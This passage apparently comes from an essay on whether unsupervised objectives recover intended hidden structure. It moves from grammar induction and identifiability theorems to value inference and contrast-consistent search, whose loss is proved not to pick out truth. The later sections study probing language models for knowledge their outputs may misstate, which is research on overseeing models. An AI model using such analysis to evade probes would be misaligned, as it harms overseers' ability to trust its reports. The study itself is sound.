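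In a simple probabilistic grammar, grouping two words lets the model use one to predict the other. The saving is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one word reduces the uncertainty about the other. De Marcken expected verbs and prepositions to have more mutual information than prepositions and nouns, since "walking" says a good deal about which preposition will follow. Writing H for the uncertainty of each word on its own and I for mutual information, the two groupings cost:

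[walking [on ice]]: H(V) + H(P) + H(N) − I(P, N)

[[walking on] ice]: H(V) + H(P) + H(N) − I(V, P)

If I(V, P) is larger, the second grouping has the higher likelihood. In one of de Marcken's artificial corpora, each of three positions had eight equally probable words, with 1 bit of mutual information between the first two positions and 0.188 bits between the last two. Under the simple grammar, a sentence takes 8 bits to encode when the first two words are grouped and 8.81 bits when the last two are grouped.

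The problem also affects programs that learn words. De Marcken describes one from 1968 that looked for words in English text without spaces and identified "edby" as a word, because "-ed" and "by" often appear next to each other in phrases like "passed by the runner". They appear together because of the syntax of the passive, not because they form a word.

De Marcken proposed letting each phrase pass its head word up to the phrase that contains it. The model can then use the verb to predict the preposition at the head of "on ice" without grouping the two into a phrase, so the linguists' structure saves both I(V, P) and I(P, N). That structure no longer loses to "walking on", but it ties with three others, two of which still group "walking on" together. Longer sentences might break the tie, because the structures pass different head words to the rest of the sentence. Still, de Marcken saw no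 reason why the best statistical model of this kind must match a linguist's grammar.

On transcribed air-travel questions like those Pereira and Schabes used, adding head words reduced the perplexity of held-out text from 92.9 to 72.1 when the training text had no brackets. Bracketing accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.7% to 74.8%. Both scores are much higher than Pereira and Schabes's 37%, but mainly because the grammar had settled on right-branching trees. De Marcken thought the corpus might be too small, or the search might have failed to use the head words well.

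Search certainly failed in a simpler test on artificial three-word sentences, where 12 of 20 runs ended in a grammar that needed 2.648 bits per word, although the other eight found grammars that needed only 2.570. All trees are equally probable at the start, so the first round of EM favours the rules that occur in the most trees, regardless of how well they predict the words. Moving from the worse grammar to a better one then requires changing three rules at once. De Marcken's paper therefore supports both explanations of the early failures, and a better search would not have fixed the objective.

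### When the wrong grammar fits better

A small artificial language shows how the objective can favor an unintended grammar even with perfect search and unlimited text. Every sentence consists of a subject, a verb and an object. The subject is a noun that has a determiner with probability 3/4, and the object is a noun that has one with probability 1/4, independently of the subject. The learner sees only part-of-speech tags and uses a dependency model like the DMV.

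Suppose first that nouns head determiners, as in the usual treebank conversion. The verb takes a noun on each side, and each noun may take a determiner. Subject and object nouns have the same tag, so the model must use a single determiner rate for both, and the best rate is the average, 1/2. At that rate, encoding whether a noun has a determiner takes 1 bit, so a sentence with two nouns takes 2 bits.

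Now suppose that determiners head nouns. On each side the verb takes either a determiner, which always takes a noun, or a noun by itself. The verb has separate probabilities for its left and right dependents, so the model can use 3/4 on the left and 1/4 on the right. The cost per side is

−(3/4) log₂(3/4) − (1/4) log₂(1/4) = 0.811 bits,

or 1.62 bits per sentence. The two grammars give the four possible sentences these probabilities:

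| Sentence | True frequency | Nouns head determiners | Determiners head nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner noun verb determiner noun | 3/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| Determiner noun verb noun | 9/16 | 1/4 | 9/16 |
| Noun verb determiner noun | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Noun verb noun | 3/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |

The unintended grammar matches the true frequencies exactly, so no grammar can have a higher expected likelihood. Its advantage is about 0.377 bits per sentence, so more text only strengthens the evidence for the wrong trees, from 377 bits at 1,000 sentences to nearly 3,800 bits at 10,000.

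An average sentence in this language has four words: a verb, two nouns and one determiner. Both grammars make the verb the root and attach bare nouns to it. But wherever there is a determiner, the unintended grammar gives the wrong head to both the determiner and its noun. That makes two errors in four words on average, so the directed attachment accuracy is 50%. (Some linguists would not call these errors, since they treat determiners as heads anyway.)

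The likeliest grammar was not the intended one because the model is misspecified and cannot represent nouns that take determiners at different rates in different positions. It can still represent the sentences perfectly by using the wrong trees, so someone who checked only the model's fit would never notice the problem.

If the subject and object have determiners at the same rate, the two grammars tie. At a rate of 1/2, for example, both need 2 bits per sentence. The noun-headed grammar can generate the text just as it really arose, so nothing is misspecified. The only error is identifiability error, because the text contains no information about which word is the head.

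A more flexible model would not fully solve the original problem either. If the rate at which a noun takes a determiner could depend on whether the noun is a subject or an object, the intended grammar would also need 1.62 bits, and the result would again be a tie. De Marcken's head words likewise produced only a tie for "walking on ice", where the simpler model had favored the wrong answer.

### Ties that no amount of text can break

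Hsu, Kakade and Liang (2012), in *Identifiability and Unmixing of Latent Parse Trees*, asked how common such ties are. They call a model family identifiable if, for almost every grammar in it, only finitely many parameter settings give the same distribution of sentences. They allow more than one setting because renaming the hidden categories never affects the sentences, and k categories can exchange names in k! ways. "Almost every" allows for exceptions that a random choice of parameters has zero probability of hitting.

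A simple case shows how a family can fail. Suppose all sentences have two words, either word may be the head, and the model uses the same probabilities for left and right dependents. With a vocabulary of ten words, the model has 99 free parameters, but the sentences determine only 54 quantities, so many different grammars must produce the same text.

For larger models, Hsu and colleagues developed a numerical test. They chose parameters at random and computed how each observable probability responds to a small change in each parameter. If some combination of changes leaves every observable probability the same, the parameters can vary continuously without affecting those probabilities, so the family is not identifiable. PCFGs failed for sentences of three, four and five words, even given the complete distribution of sentences. Hsu and colleagues believe PCFGs fail at every length. A restricted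 PCFG, in which the two parts of a phrase are independent, passed when the sentences were long enough. Simple dependency models passed for sentences of three or more words, using only statistics about pairs of words.

These results apply to somewhat artificial models, because Hsu and colleagues assumed that every tree shape is equally probable and left valence out of their dependency models. Passing the test also does not rule out ties like the one between nouns and determiners, since the definition allows rare exceptions, including grammars in which many probabilities are exactly 0 or 1.

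In *Consistent Unsupervised Estimators for Anchored PCFGs*, Clark and Fijalkow (2020) described a favourable exception, a class of PCFGs that a learner can recover from sentences alone. The main condition is that every category has an anchor, a word that belongs to that category and to no other. In English, "he" might be an anchor for noun phrases. Two further conditions limit ambiguity. Adding any new rule must make new sentences possible, and for every rule there must be some sentence that requires it at a particular place. Clark and Fijalkow proved that two grammars that meet these conditions and give every sentence the same probability are identical except for the names of their categories. They also gave an algorithm that gets as close as desired to the true grammar, given enough sentences.

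The algorithm compares contexts. Suppose a, b and c are anchors for the categories A, B and C. The grammar contains a rule that builds A from B and C exactly when the sequence "b c" can occur everywhere that a can. The log weight of the rule is, up to a constant, the mutual information between b and c minus a penalty for any difference between the contexts of a and those of "b c". So the algorithm uses word association, the statistic behind "edby", but it treats two words that often occur together as a phrase only if the pair can also replace a single word. This requirement is close to the substitution test linguists use.

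In a 2021 summary of the work, Clark and Fijalkow explain that anchors alone are enough for the algorithm to find a grammar that generates the right set of sentences. With the condition on new rules it also finds the right rules, and with all three conditions it finds the right probabilities too. In simulations, they generated 100 artificial grammars, each with 10 categories and 1,000 words, and sampled a million sentences from each. None strictly met the conditions, but a practical variant of the algorithm recovered trees well when ambiguity was low, and its accuracy declined smoothly as ambiguity increased.

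The result for anchored grammars is consistent with the one from Hsu and colleagues. A PCFG with random parameters gives some probability to every possible rule, while an anchored grammar leaves most rules out, so choosing parameters at random would never produce an anchored grammar. Together, the two theorems mean that what a learner can recover from text depends on facts about the language that the text alone may not establish.

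English meets the conditions only in part. Clark and Fijalkow checked a corpus of speech to a child and found that 70% of noun phrases were single words, with "he" as a perfect anchor. Only 1.7% of clauses were single words, and they found no anchor for clauses. In the online discussion of a later paper, *Beyond Chomsky normal form* (Clark, 2021), Clark agreed that anchoring is "too strong in general". That paper extends the result to grammars whose phrases need not have exactly two parts. A more basic problem is that the proof assumes the sentences come from a PCFG. Clark and Fijalkow call this assumption "dramatically false" for natural language because, for example, a verb and its subject depend on each other's meaning. They removed the identifiability error for an interesting class of grammars, but the approximation error remains on real text.

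### Hidden factors in images

Researchers who study images have had similar trouble. They want a neural network to learn a disentangled representation, in which each number stands for one factor, such as an object's position or colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible from images alone without further assumptions. For any set of independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new number depends on every factor and the overall distribution stays the same. With two independent, normally distributed factors of equal variance, for instance, one can rotate the plane by 45 degrees. The model can undo the rotation when it generates an image, so the images are identical, but each number now mixes the two factors. (A similar theorem shows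 that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency loss used in contrast-consistent search.)

The theorem covers arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues note that real images may have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. To test existing methods, they trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, seven datasets and 50 random seeds for each setting. The choice of training objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Adding the strength of the objective's main setting raised this to 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. As with Smith's parsers, some runs were much better than others, but no unsupervised score, including the approximate likelihood, reliably identified the good ones.

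They also chose settings using data with known factors and applied them to other data. When only the random seed changed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, not much better than chance, when the measure changed too. Labels on one task were therefore a poor guide to which unsupervised model to trust on another, though these were simple, mostly synthetic images, and transfer may work better elsewhere.

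More recent theoretical results are mixed. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) proves that if the distribution of the hidden variables is left flexible, exact identifiability fails for almost all parameters. A change in the hidden distribution can always offset a small change in the parameters, even if its mean, its variance and any finite number of further moments are fixed. However, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, prove that some misspecified models can still recover the hidden variables. The models they study wrongly assume that the observations are independent given the hidden variables, but recovery is possible if the violation is limited and the hidden structure is sparse enough.

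Maximum likelihood can give the right answer even when the model is wrong. *Misspecified Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Non-Uniform Group Orbit Recovery* (2025) studies how to reconstruct a signal from noisy copies, each changed by a random transformation such as a rotation. It shows that someone who assumes the wrong distribution of transformations still recovers the signal as the data grow, although only up to a transformation and with less precision. So misspecification alone does not show that the likeliest answer is wrong. That depends on whether the model can improve its fit by changing the hidden variable, as the DMV can by changing heads.

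### From parse trees to human values

Steinhardt's 2017 essay applies the problem to a more consequential hidden variable, what people value. It is hard to write down everything a good driver cares about, so one might try to infer it from how expert drivers behave. This requires a model of how values lead to actions. If the model is wrong, for example because it ignores a common human error, the best fit may attribute the error to the driver's values. Likewise, the model in the determiner example could not give nouns two different rates, so the best fit moved the difference to the verb and changed the trees.

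The model's mistakes can distort the values it infers in other ways too. In Steinhardt's example of drinks bought in unrecorded weather, the model might also become less certain about people's tastes, or underestimate how strongly they prefer one drink to another and attribute more of their choices to chance. Steinhardt expects a mixture of these effects in practice, which would systematically bias the conclusions. Unlike overfitting, this bias would not go away with more data. When a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship, the best line depends on which part of the curve the data cover, however many points there are.

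Hidden variables can remain unidentified even when the model is correct and data are plentiful. In the determiner example with equal rates, the model is correct, but the text is not enough to determine which word is the head. One commenter on the essay was therefore too optimistic in arguing that this failure occurs only when the model is misspecified. Another doubted that a well-specified model of human preferences is possible at all, and suggested that it might have to include every neuron in a person's brain.

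Steinhardt proposes requiring a model to predict well in a wide range of hypothetical situations as well as on the data at hand. The model would then have to correctly infer any part of a person's values that would affect their behaviour in one of those situations. Economists who study timber auctions need something like this, because they want to know how bidders would act under different rules. Linguists' tests for phrases are arguably similar, since they depend on which other sentences would be possible, such as "it is on ice that I walked". But Steinhardt admits that it is unclear how to train a model this way, because usually nobody has observed the hypothetical situations.

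## What repaired grammar induction, and how much human knowledge it used

Parsers that learn without trees improved despite the faults of likelihood as a training objective. Premise 4 is that the repairs relied largely on human knowledge, some of which people would lack for tasks beyond human ability. To test this premise, we need to ask what people had to know to make each repair work.

People can supply knowledge as general constraints or as case-by-case labels. A general constraint, such as "most dependencies are short", covers all sentences, and someone can write it without parsing any particular one. A case-by-case label is a judgement about one sentence or word. People can often state general constraints on questions they cannot answer, but they cannot label those questions. Carroll and Charniak's six prohibitions were general constraints, while the brackets that Pereira and Schabes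 added to their air-travel sentences were case-by-case labels. Both worked very well, so we cannot tell from accuracy alone which kind of knowledge a repair needs.

### Hand-assigned tags and short sentences

In *Corpus-Based Induction of Syntactic Structure* (2004), Klein and Manning trained the DMV on newspaper sentences of at most ten words, replacing each word with its part-of-speech tag from the treebank. The training data contained no trees, but people had assigned or checked every tag. These tags are case-by-case labels, although tagging words is an easier task than parsing sentences.

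An earlier model by Mark Paskin learned from over 30 million words of raw newswire, without part-of-speech tags. It did slightly worse than chance, with 39.7% of its links correct (ignoring direction) against 41.7% for random trees. Klein and Manning thought this was because it linked words with high mutual information, such as "congress" and "bill", whether or not they were syntactically related. Replacing words with tags removes most such associations from the data.

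Headden, McClosky and Charniak (2008), in *Evaluating Unsupervised Part-of-Speech Tagging for Grammar Induction*, measured how much the DMV's accuracy depended on hand-assigned tags. They induced tags from raw text with 22 configurations of unsupervised taggers, then trained the DMV on each set of tags. The DMV attached 45.4% of words correctly with hand-assigned tags, and between 20.7% and 39.3% with induced tags, averaged over ten runs. Induced tags therefore lowered accuracy by at least six points, and a researcher without a treebank would have struggled to find even the 39.3% configuration. None of the standard measures of tag quality correlated well with parsing accuracy. The two best taggers by one of these measures matched the hand-assigned tags on 72% of words, but the DMV's accuracy with their tags was only 31.5% and 34.3%. The tagger that produced the 39.3% result matched the hand-assigned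 tags on 58% of words.

Three years later, the hand-assigned tags proved unnecessary. Spitkovsky, Alshawi and colleagues (2011), in *Unsupervised Dependency Parsing without Gold Part-of-Speech Tags*, found that such tags help mainly because they can differ by context, as when "plans" is a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. When they allowed each word only one hand-assigned tag, the advantage over induced tags disappeared. They then let the induced tags vary with context, and their parser reached 59.1% on all sentences of the standard test section, 0.7 points more than with hand-assigned tags.

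Limiting training to short sentences requires counting words but no judgement about syntax. But many of the tests were also limited to short sentences, which makes the results look better than they are. The best parser that Spitkovsky and colleagues trained in 2010 scored 65.3% on test sentences of up to ten words and 47.9% on sentences of all lengths.

### Hints about what trees look like

EM needs a starting point, and Klein and Manning designed one by hand. In their initial guess, every word takes the same number of dependents, and nearby words are more likely dependents than distant ones, with the weight of a link inversely proportional to a constant plus the distance between the two words. They wanted to "point the model in the vague general direction" of plausible trees. The DMV then attached 43.2% of words correctly, the first published result to beat the simple rule of linking every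 word to its neighbour, which scored 33.6%. The model's most common disagreement with the treebank was making determiners the heads of noun phrases, as in the artificial language described earlier. When Klein and Manning changed the treebank's convention to match, the score rose to 55.7%.

How much the hint helped depended on the rest of the system. In Smith's runs, a hand-designed start of this kind led to 41.6% accuracy, and a uniform start led to 22.7%. But when Noji compared the two across 19 languages, using a newer version of the DMV and a rule about function words, the hand-designed start raised average accuracy only from 49.2% to 49.8%.

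Smith and Eisner (2006), in *Annealing Structural Bias in Multilingual Weighted Grammar Induction*, made the preference for nearby words part of the training objective. They multiplied the probability of each tree by a factor that depends on the total length of its dependencies:

p′(x, z) ∝ p(x, z) · exp(δ · Σ |i − j|)

The sum runs over all pairs of a head at position i and a dependent at position j. A negative δ lowers the weight of trees with long dependencies. With δ = −0.6, for instance, stretching one link from one word to three multiplies the tree's weight by e^(−1.2), or about 0.30. This preference for short dependencies is reasonable because 95% of dependencies in the English data span at most four words. It raised accuracy in English from 41.6% to 61.8%.

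Gains in the other five languages ranged from 1.1 points in Mandarin to 14.3 in Turkish. Smith and Eisner used labelled trees to choose δ separately for each language, so the constraint is less purely general than it looks. In German, the best fixed value they tried was +0.2, which favours longer dependencies, so somebody who knew only that most dependencies are short would not have chosen it.

They also tried starting with a strong preference for short dependencies and gradually relaxing it. This raised the German score from 54.4% to 70.0%, but English reached only 53.8%, less than with a fixed preference. Continuing past δ = 0, where there is no preference, until the objective favoured long dependencies worked much better. The results depended heavily on the stopping point, which they again chose using labelled trees.

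Limits on nesting depth also come from general knowledge, here about human memory. Jin and colleagues, whose system used no tags, found that runs limited to two levels parsed significantly better than unlimited runs (p = 0.017). The limit seems mainly to have helped the search, because the best unlimited runs did about as well as the best limited ones, and unlimited runs mostly settled on two-level trees anyway. The limited system reached an F1 of 63.1 on English test sentences of up to 20 words. It had little human help apart from three settings that the researchers tuned on labelled development sentences. It scored much lower in Chinese (38.9) and German (40.8), but the German treebank's trees are so flat that a parser limited to two-way splits could not have exceeded 67.5.

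### Universal rules

Some researchers gave the learner explicit rules of grammar. In *Using Universal Linguistic Knowledge to Guide Grammar Induction* (2010), Naseem, Chen and colleagues wrote one set of rules for all languages, listing pairs of categories that commonly form a dependency. Noji counts 12 rules, including that verbs take nouns and that adpositions take nouns. Training required a minimum share of the inferred dependencies to follow the rules. Naseem and colleagues report a significant improvement over earlier unsupervised methods across six languages.

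Noji compared a single rule about the root, the word on which the rest of the sentence depends, with the other kinds of hint, using the same 19 languages and sentences of up to 15 words. A weak version of the rule required the root to be a verb or a noun, while a stronger version required it to be a verb whenever the sentence had one. The nesting limit in the table allowed one phrase to sit in the middle of another only if the inner phrase had at most three words.

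| Attachment accuracy (%) | No rule about the root | Verb or noun | Verb if there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other hint | 49.2 | 49.3 | 56.7 |
| Nesting limit | 51.8 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Preference for short dependencies | 53.5 | 52.9 | 56.9 |

The strong rule added 7.5 points by itself, more than either of the other hints. Once it was in place, the nesting limit added 1.5 points and the preference for short dependencies added 0.2. So these repairs overlap, and adding up the gains from separate papers would overstate their combined effect.

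Noji reports an average of 56.0% for Naseem's model on another collection of ten languages, with sentences of up to ten words. The DMV with the strong root rule and some rules about function words scored 57.7%, and adding a nesting limit raised this to 62.0%. A few well-chosen facts about grammar apparently worked at least as well as a longer list.

A parser can apply a general rule such as "the root is a verb" only if it has a way to identify verbs. Noji's parser and Naseem's both used tags in their input for this, so their general rules depended on labels on individual words. Induced word classes would not directly replace these tags, because somebody would still have to work out which class contains the verbs.

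Some of the help came from knowledge of the treebanks' annotation conventions rather than of the languages. Noji prohibited function words such as determiners and auxiliaries from having dependents, because the treebanks in the 19-language collection follow that convention. The rule was meant to keep disputed conventions from distorting the comparison, and every model in the table had it, including the one with no other hint. The rule also settles many attachments in advance. Noji attributes much of the variation in accuracy between languages to the share of function words, which was 45% in Japanese and under 10% in Finnish, where most scores were low.

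A constraint can raise accuracy even when it describes the language badly. Japanese has more nesting than most of the languages Noji examined, yet a strict nesting limit raised accuracy from 56.1% to 76.7%. The limit pushed the model towards trees that branch in only one direction, with the root at the end of the sentence. Japanese phrases usually put the head last, so these trees roughly approximated the correct ones. Noji acknowledges that the model had not captured Japanese syntax correctly.

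### Labels for choosing a model

Smith's thesis reports one of the largest improvements of the period, from 41.6% to 66.7% accuracy on English sentences of up to ten words. None of the training methods used trees. But Smith trained models with many different settings and kept the one that parsed a set of labelled development sentences most accurately, a practice called supervised model selection. Smith needed a criterion other than likelihood because likelihood correlated only weakly with accuracy.

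The rise to 66.7% therefore combines better training with selection by labels. Smith and Eisner give figures that help separate the two. They trained 18 plain EM models per language, one for each combination of three starting points and six levels of smoothing. They also tested contrastive estimation, which maximizes the probability of each sentence relative to corrupted versions of it. The variant shown here corrupts a sentence by deleting one word or swapping two neighbouring words. It relies on the human knowledge that such changes usually make a sentence worse. "Own score" in the table means the method's training objective on unlabelled development sentences.

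| Accuracy (%) | EM, own score | EM, labelled trees | Contrastive, own score | Contrastive, labelled trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 19.8 | 54.4 | 59.3 | 63.4 |
| English | 41.6 | 41.6 | 56.6 | 57.4 |
| Bulgarian | 44.6 | 45.6 | 26.0 | 40.5 |
| Mandarin | 37.2 | 50.0 | 24.2 | 41.1 |
| Turkish | 41.2 | 48.0 | 38.6 | 58.2 |
| Portuguese | 37.4 | 42.3 | 59.8 | 71.8 |

In English, using labels to select models hardly mattered. Contrastive estimation reached 56.6% without them, so at least 15 of the 25 points in Smith's headline result didn't require labels for selection. Someone still had to choose the set of corruptions, though, and a different set scored only 37.2%. English was also unusual, since selecting with labels added an average of 10 points for EM and 11 for contrastive estimation across the six languages. In German, selecting by likelihood gave the worst of the 18 EM models.

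Selection uses very little of the information in the labels. Choosing one of 18 models conveys at most log₂ 18, or about 4.2 bits, and it can only pick a parser that unsupervised training has already produced. Smith also notes that surprisingly few labelled sentences are enough. This is promising for tasks where people can check only a few answers, though selection still requires some.

If a few labels are available, it may be better to train a supervised parser on them than to use them to tune an unsupervised one. Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020), in *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, looked at several unsupervised neural parsers whose developers had tuned them on 1,700 labelled sentences. They trained an ordinary supervised parser on the same sentences, and it beat all the unsupervised ones by a wide margin. It still did so with only 50 sentences for training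 and five for development. They recommended that researchers either tune their parsers without any labels or compare them with a supervised parser that has the same labels. The result shows that parsers described as unsupervised were using more labelled data than a supervised parser needed to beat them, but it does not show that they owed most of their accuracy to tuning.

Labels can also be partial. *Improved Latent Tree Induction with Distant Supervision via Span Constraints* (Xu, Drozdov and colleagues, 2021) started from DIORA, a neural parser that learns by predicting each word from its context. It added about 58,000 hand-marked names of people, places and other entities, and trained the parser to treat each name as a phrase. F1 rose from 56.8 to 61.9 in the best run. Without retraining, forcing the names to be phrases during parsing raised F1 only to 57.5, so most of the gain came from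 what the parser had learned about other parts of the sentence. A list of 1.5 million names extracted automatically from Wikipedia raised F1 by about two points, although only half of its matches were phrases in the treebank.

### Repairs that needed less help

Viterbi training, which learns from only the most probable tree for each sentence, made the hand-designed start much less important. Spitkovsky and colleagues began with uniform probabilities, trained on sentences of up to 15 words, and smoothed by adding one to every count. The DMV reached 44.8% on all sentences of the test section, compared with the previous best of 44.1% from ordinary EM with a hand-designed start. Better starting models raised the Viterbi result to 47.9%, so a better start now added about three points.

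They also managed to choose a starting model without using trees. From 45 candidates, one for each limit on sentence length, they picked the one with the lowest cross-entropy on sentences of up to 15 words. Further training with ordinary EM produced a parser that scored 46.2%, and the best Viterbi runs started from this parser. But the input was still hand-assigned tags, and the researchers had plotted treebank accuracy for all 45 limits, so the trees probably influenced the choice of 15 words.

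For choosing among finished grammars, Jin and Schuler, in *Variance of average surprisal* (2019), proposed a criterion that needs no labels in the language concerned. The surprisal of a sentence is its negative log probability, and dividing by the number of words gives the average surprisal, sᵢ. The criterion is the variance of this figure across the N sentences of a corpus:

VAS = (1/N) Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)²

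Here s̄ is the mean of the sᵢ. Suppose a corpus has two sentences of equal length. One grammar gives them 3 and 5 bits per word, and another gives them 4 bits each. The likelihoods are the same, but VAS is 1 for the first grammar and 0 for the second, so the first scores better on the criterion.

Jin and Schuler's explanation is that languages separate function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words. A grammar that puts the common function words into small, separate categories makes them highly predictable, so sentences with many of them have much lower surprisal per word than sentences with few. Surprisal per word varies less between sentences under a grammar that mixes common and rare words in the same categories.

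They trained 30 grammars for each language and, on 12 development languages, compared likelihood with five other measures for choosing among them. VAS correlated best with recall, the share of treebank phrases that a grammar finds. They then tested VAS on 25 other languages. Choosing by likelihood gave an average recall of 52.7%, choosing by VAS gave 56.7%, and always choosing the best grammar would have given 61.8%. VAS therefore closed a little under half of the gap between likelihood and the best possible choice.

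Results for individual languages varied widely around the average. Selecting by VAS gave a better grammar than selecting by likelihood in 13 languages, an equally good one in four and a worse one in eight. In Italian, recall rose from 38.4% to 68.9%, but in Slovenian it fell from 67.2% to 36.0%. Nobody could have noticed the failure in Slovenian without Slovenian trees.

VAS is still the best example here of a criterion that people validated in languages with labels and then applied in others. Selecting it from six candidates required labels in 12 languages, but researchers could then use it to choose grammars in other languages without labels. Jin and Schuler used it only to compare grammars already trained on likelihood. It would probably work less well as a training objective, because a grammar can increase the variance by making some sentences extremely improbable.

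### Knowledge from a pretrained language model

A third kind of repair uses the knowledge in a pretrained language model. Cao, Kitaev and Klein (2020), in *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests*, automated linguists' tests for phrases, such as whether a sentence is still grammatical when "it" replaces a group of words. They trained the language model, RoBERTa, to distinguish real sentences from corrupted ones, then used its scores for the altered sentences to decide which groups of words were phrases. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, this parser averaged an F1 of 62.8, against 55.2 for the compound PCFG. Xu and colleagues point out that it has far more parameters than the other parsers and uses a small amount of supervision to generate the tests.

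This partly meets Steinhardt's request for a model that has to get hypothetical situations right as well as observed ones. The difficulty was that usually nobody has observed the hypothetical situations, but a pretrained model can estimate whether a sentence nobody has written would be grammatical.

Junjie Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced likelihood as the training objective in *Improving Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Maximizing Semantic Information*. They used a language model to paraphrase sentences, reasoning that word sequences that stay intact when a sentence is paraphrased tend to carry a unit of meaning and so tend to be phrases. They then trained PCFGs to favour trees containing the most informative of these sequences. The new objective correlated with parsing accuracy more strongly than likelihood did, and F1 rose by an average of 7.85 points across five kinds of PCFG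 and four languages.

It's hard to say whether this counts as human knowledge. Nobody gave the language model parse trees or grammar rules for the task. But its training data included an enormous amount of human writing, nearly all of it by people who know their language's grammar, and developers usually also use human demonstrations to train the models that write paraphrases. A model may judge grammar well because grammatical sentences are so common in its training data, which contains few correct answers to questions that no human can answer.

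### How far premise 4 holds

Nearly every repair put some human knowledge back, so the first half of premise 4 is broadly right. But the knowledge built into the training methods was mostly general, and researchers later found ways to do without some of the case-by-case labels, such as by replacing hand-assigned tags with induced ones. With Viterbi training, the hand-designed initialization added only a few points. It would be wrong to claim that unsupervised parsing worked only because people put the answers back in.

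Researchers needed labelled trees much more when deciding which repair to use and how strongly to apply it. Smith and Eisner used them to set the preference for short dependencies, and Jin and Schuler used them to pick VAS over five other plausible criteria. These decisions required few labels, and those for VAS came from other languages. But many of the ideas sounded sensible in advance, and some made parsing worse in particular languages. A researcher with the same ideas and no treebank in any language would have had little basis for choosing between them.

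## Labels chosen because they are consistent with each other

According to premise 3, label-free objectives for language models share the weakness that made likelihood a poor guide to parse trees. Methods that look for consistent labels are a good way to check this, because researchers have proved what one method's score fails to determine and have tested several of the methods on questions with known answers.

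### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) answers yes-no questions using a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a text. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) started from the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. They expected few features in a language model other than truth to follow this pattern. If so, searching for features that follow it might find knowledge stored in the model, even when the model's output is false.

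Burns and colleagues first turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both texts, and its activations at the end of each give two vectors, φ⁺ and φ⁻. These vectors differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because one text is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, they subtract the average "Yes" vector from each "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from each "No" vector, which they call normalization.

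A linear probe then turns each vector into a probability that the text is true:

p = σ(θ·φ + b)

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only the direction θ and the offset b, and the language model itself stays as it is. The loss for each question has two terms:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence by requiring one of the two probabilities to be close to 0. The second term would not be enough by itself either, because a probe could satisfy it by giving every text a probability of 0. After training, the answer to a question depends on whether the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5. (The loss does not determine which side means "Yes", and the evaluation used labels to settle that.)

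Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times from random starting points and kept the one with the lowest loss, much as a grammar researcher might keep the run with the highest likelihood. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. CCS also stayed accurate when a list of absurd answers came before the question, including the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The list lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The absurdity may not have been the cause, since a list of correct answers had a similar effect.

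The direction was also easy to find. Sometimes a single contrast pair was enough. A much simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), scored 70.1% without the CCS loss. It finds the direction along which the differences between paired vectors vary most. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that truth is a salient feature of the models' activations. But it could also mean that such methods find whatever feature is most salient, which happened to be truth on these datasets.

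### Any yes-no feature can satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out knowledge. Let h be any feature that assigns each question a 0 or a 1, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Take a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its two loss terms are

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0

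min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

Neither term can be negative, so no probe can have a lower loss. The probe's answer is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h. A probe that counts letters therefore has the same loss as a probe that reports the truth.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. To change any probe's answers on any set of questions, we can replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ on those questions. This only changes the sign of the quantity inside the first square, so the square stays the same. The second term also stays the same if it treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 as equally confident, which requires a small correction that Farquhar and colleagues made to the original loss. So for any pattern of answers, there is a probe with exactly the same loss as the original probe.

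In Liang and Klein's terms, this is identifiability error, like the tie between nouns and determiners as heads when both positions have the same determiner rate. It is more extreme than the ties in grammar induction, where the sentences rule out most grammars, because the CCS loss rules out no pattern of answers.

The theorem applies to probes that can give any text any probability, whereas a real CCS probe is linear. A linear probe can count letters only if the activations happen to encode the result along some direction. Farquhar and colleagues say they have shown that wrong probes with optimal loss exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. Supervised learning also has bad optimal solutions, since a flexible enough probe could memorize the training labels and answer new questions arbitrarily, but this doesn't mean that supervised learning fails.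 Unlike the CCS loss, however, a supervised loss penalizes wrong answers on the training questions.

No linear probe can reach a loss of zero, because that requires probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, which σ never produces, but some features let a probe come closer than others. Suppose the two vectors of each pair lie at +1 and −1 along one direction, and at +2 and −2 along another that corresponds to a different feature. With b = 0 and θ of length one, the first direction gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 and a loss of 0.072. The second gives 0.88 and 0.12 and a loss of 0.014. Lengthening θ would reduce both losses, but at any given length the feature with the wider separation has the lower loss. If the first direction is truth and the second is something else, training picks the wrong one, as it did in the artificial language where subjects and objects had different determiner rates.

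### Inserted words and Alice's opinion
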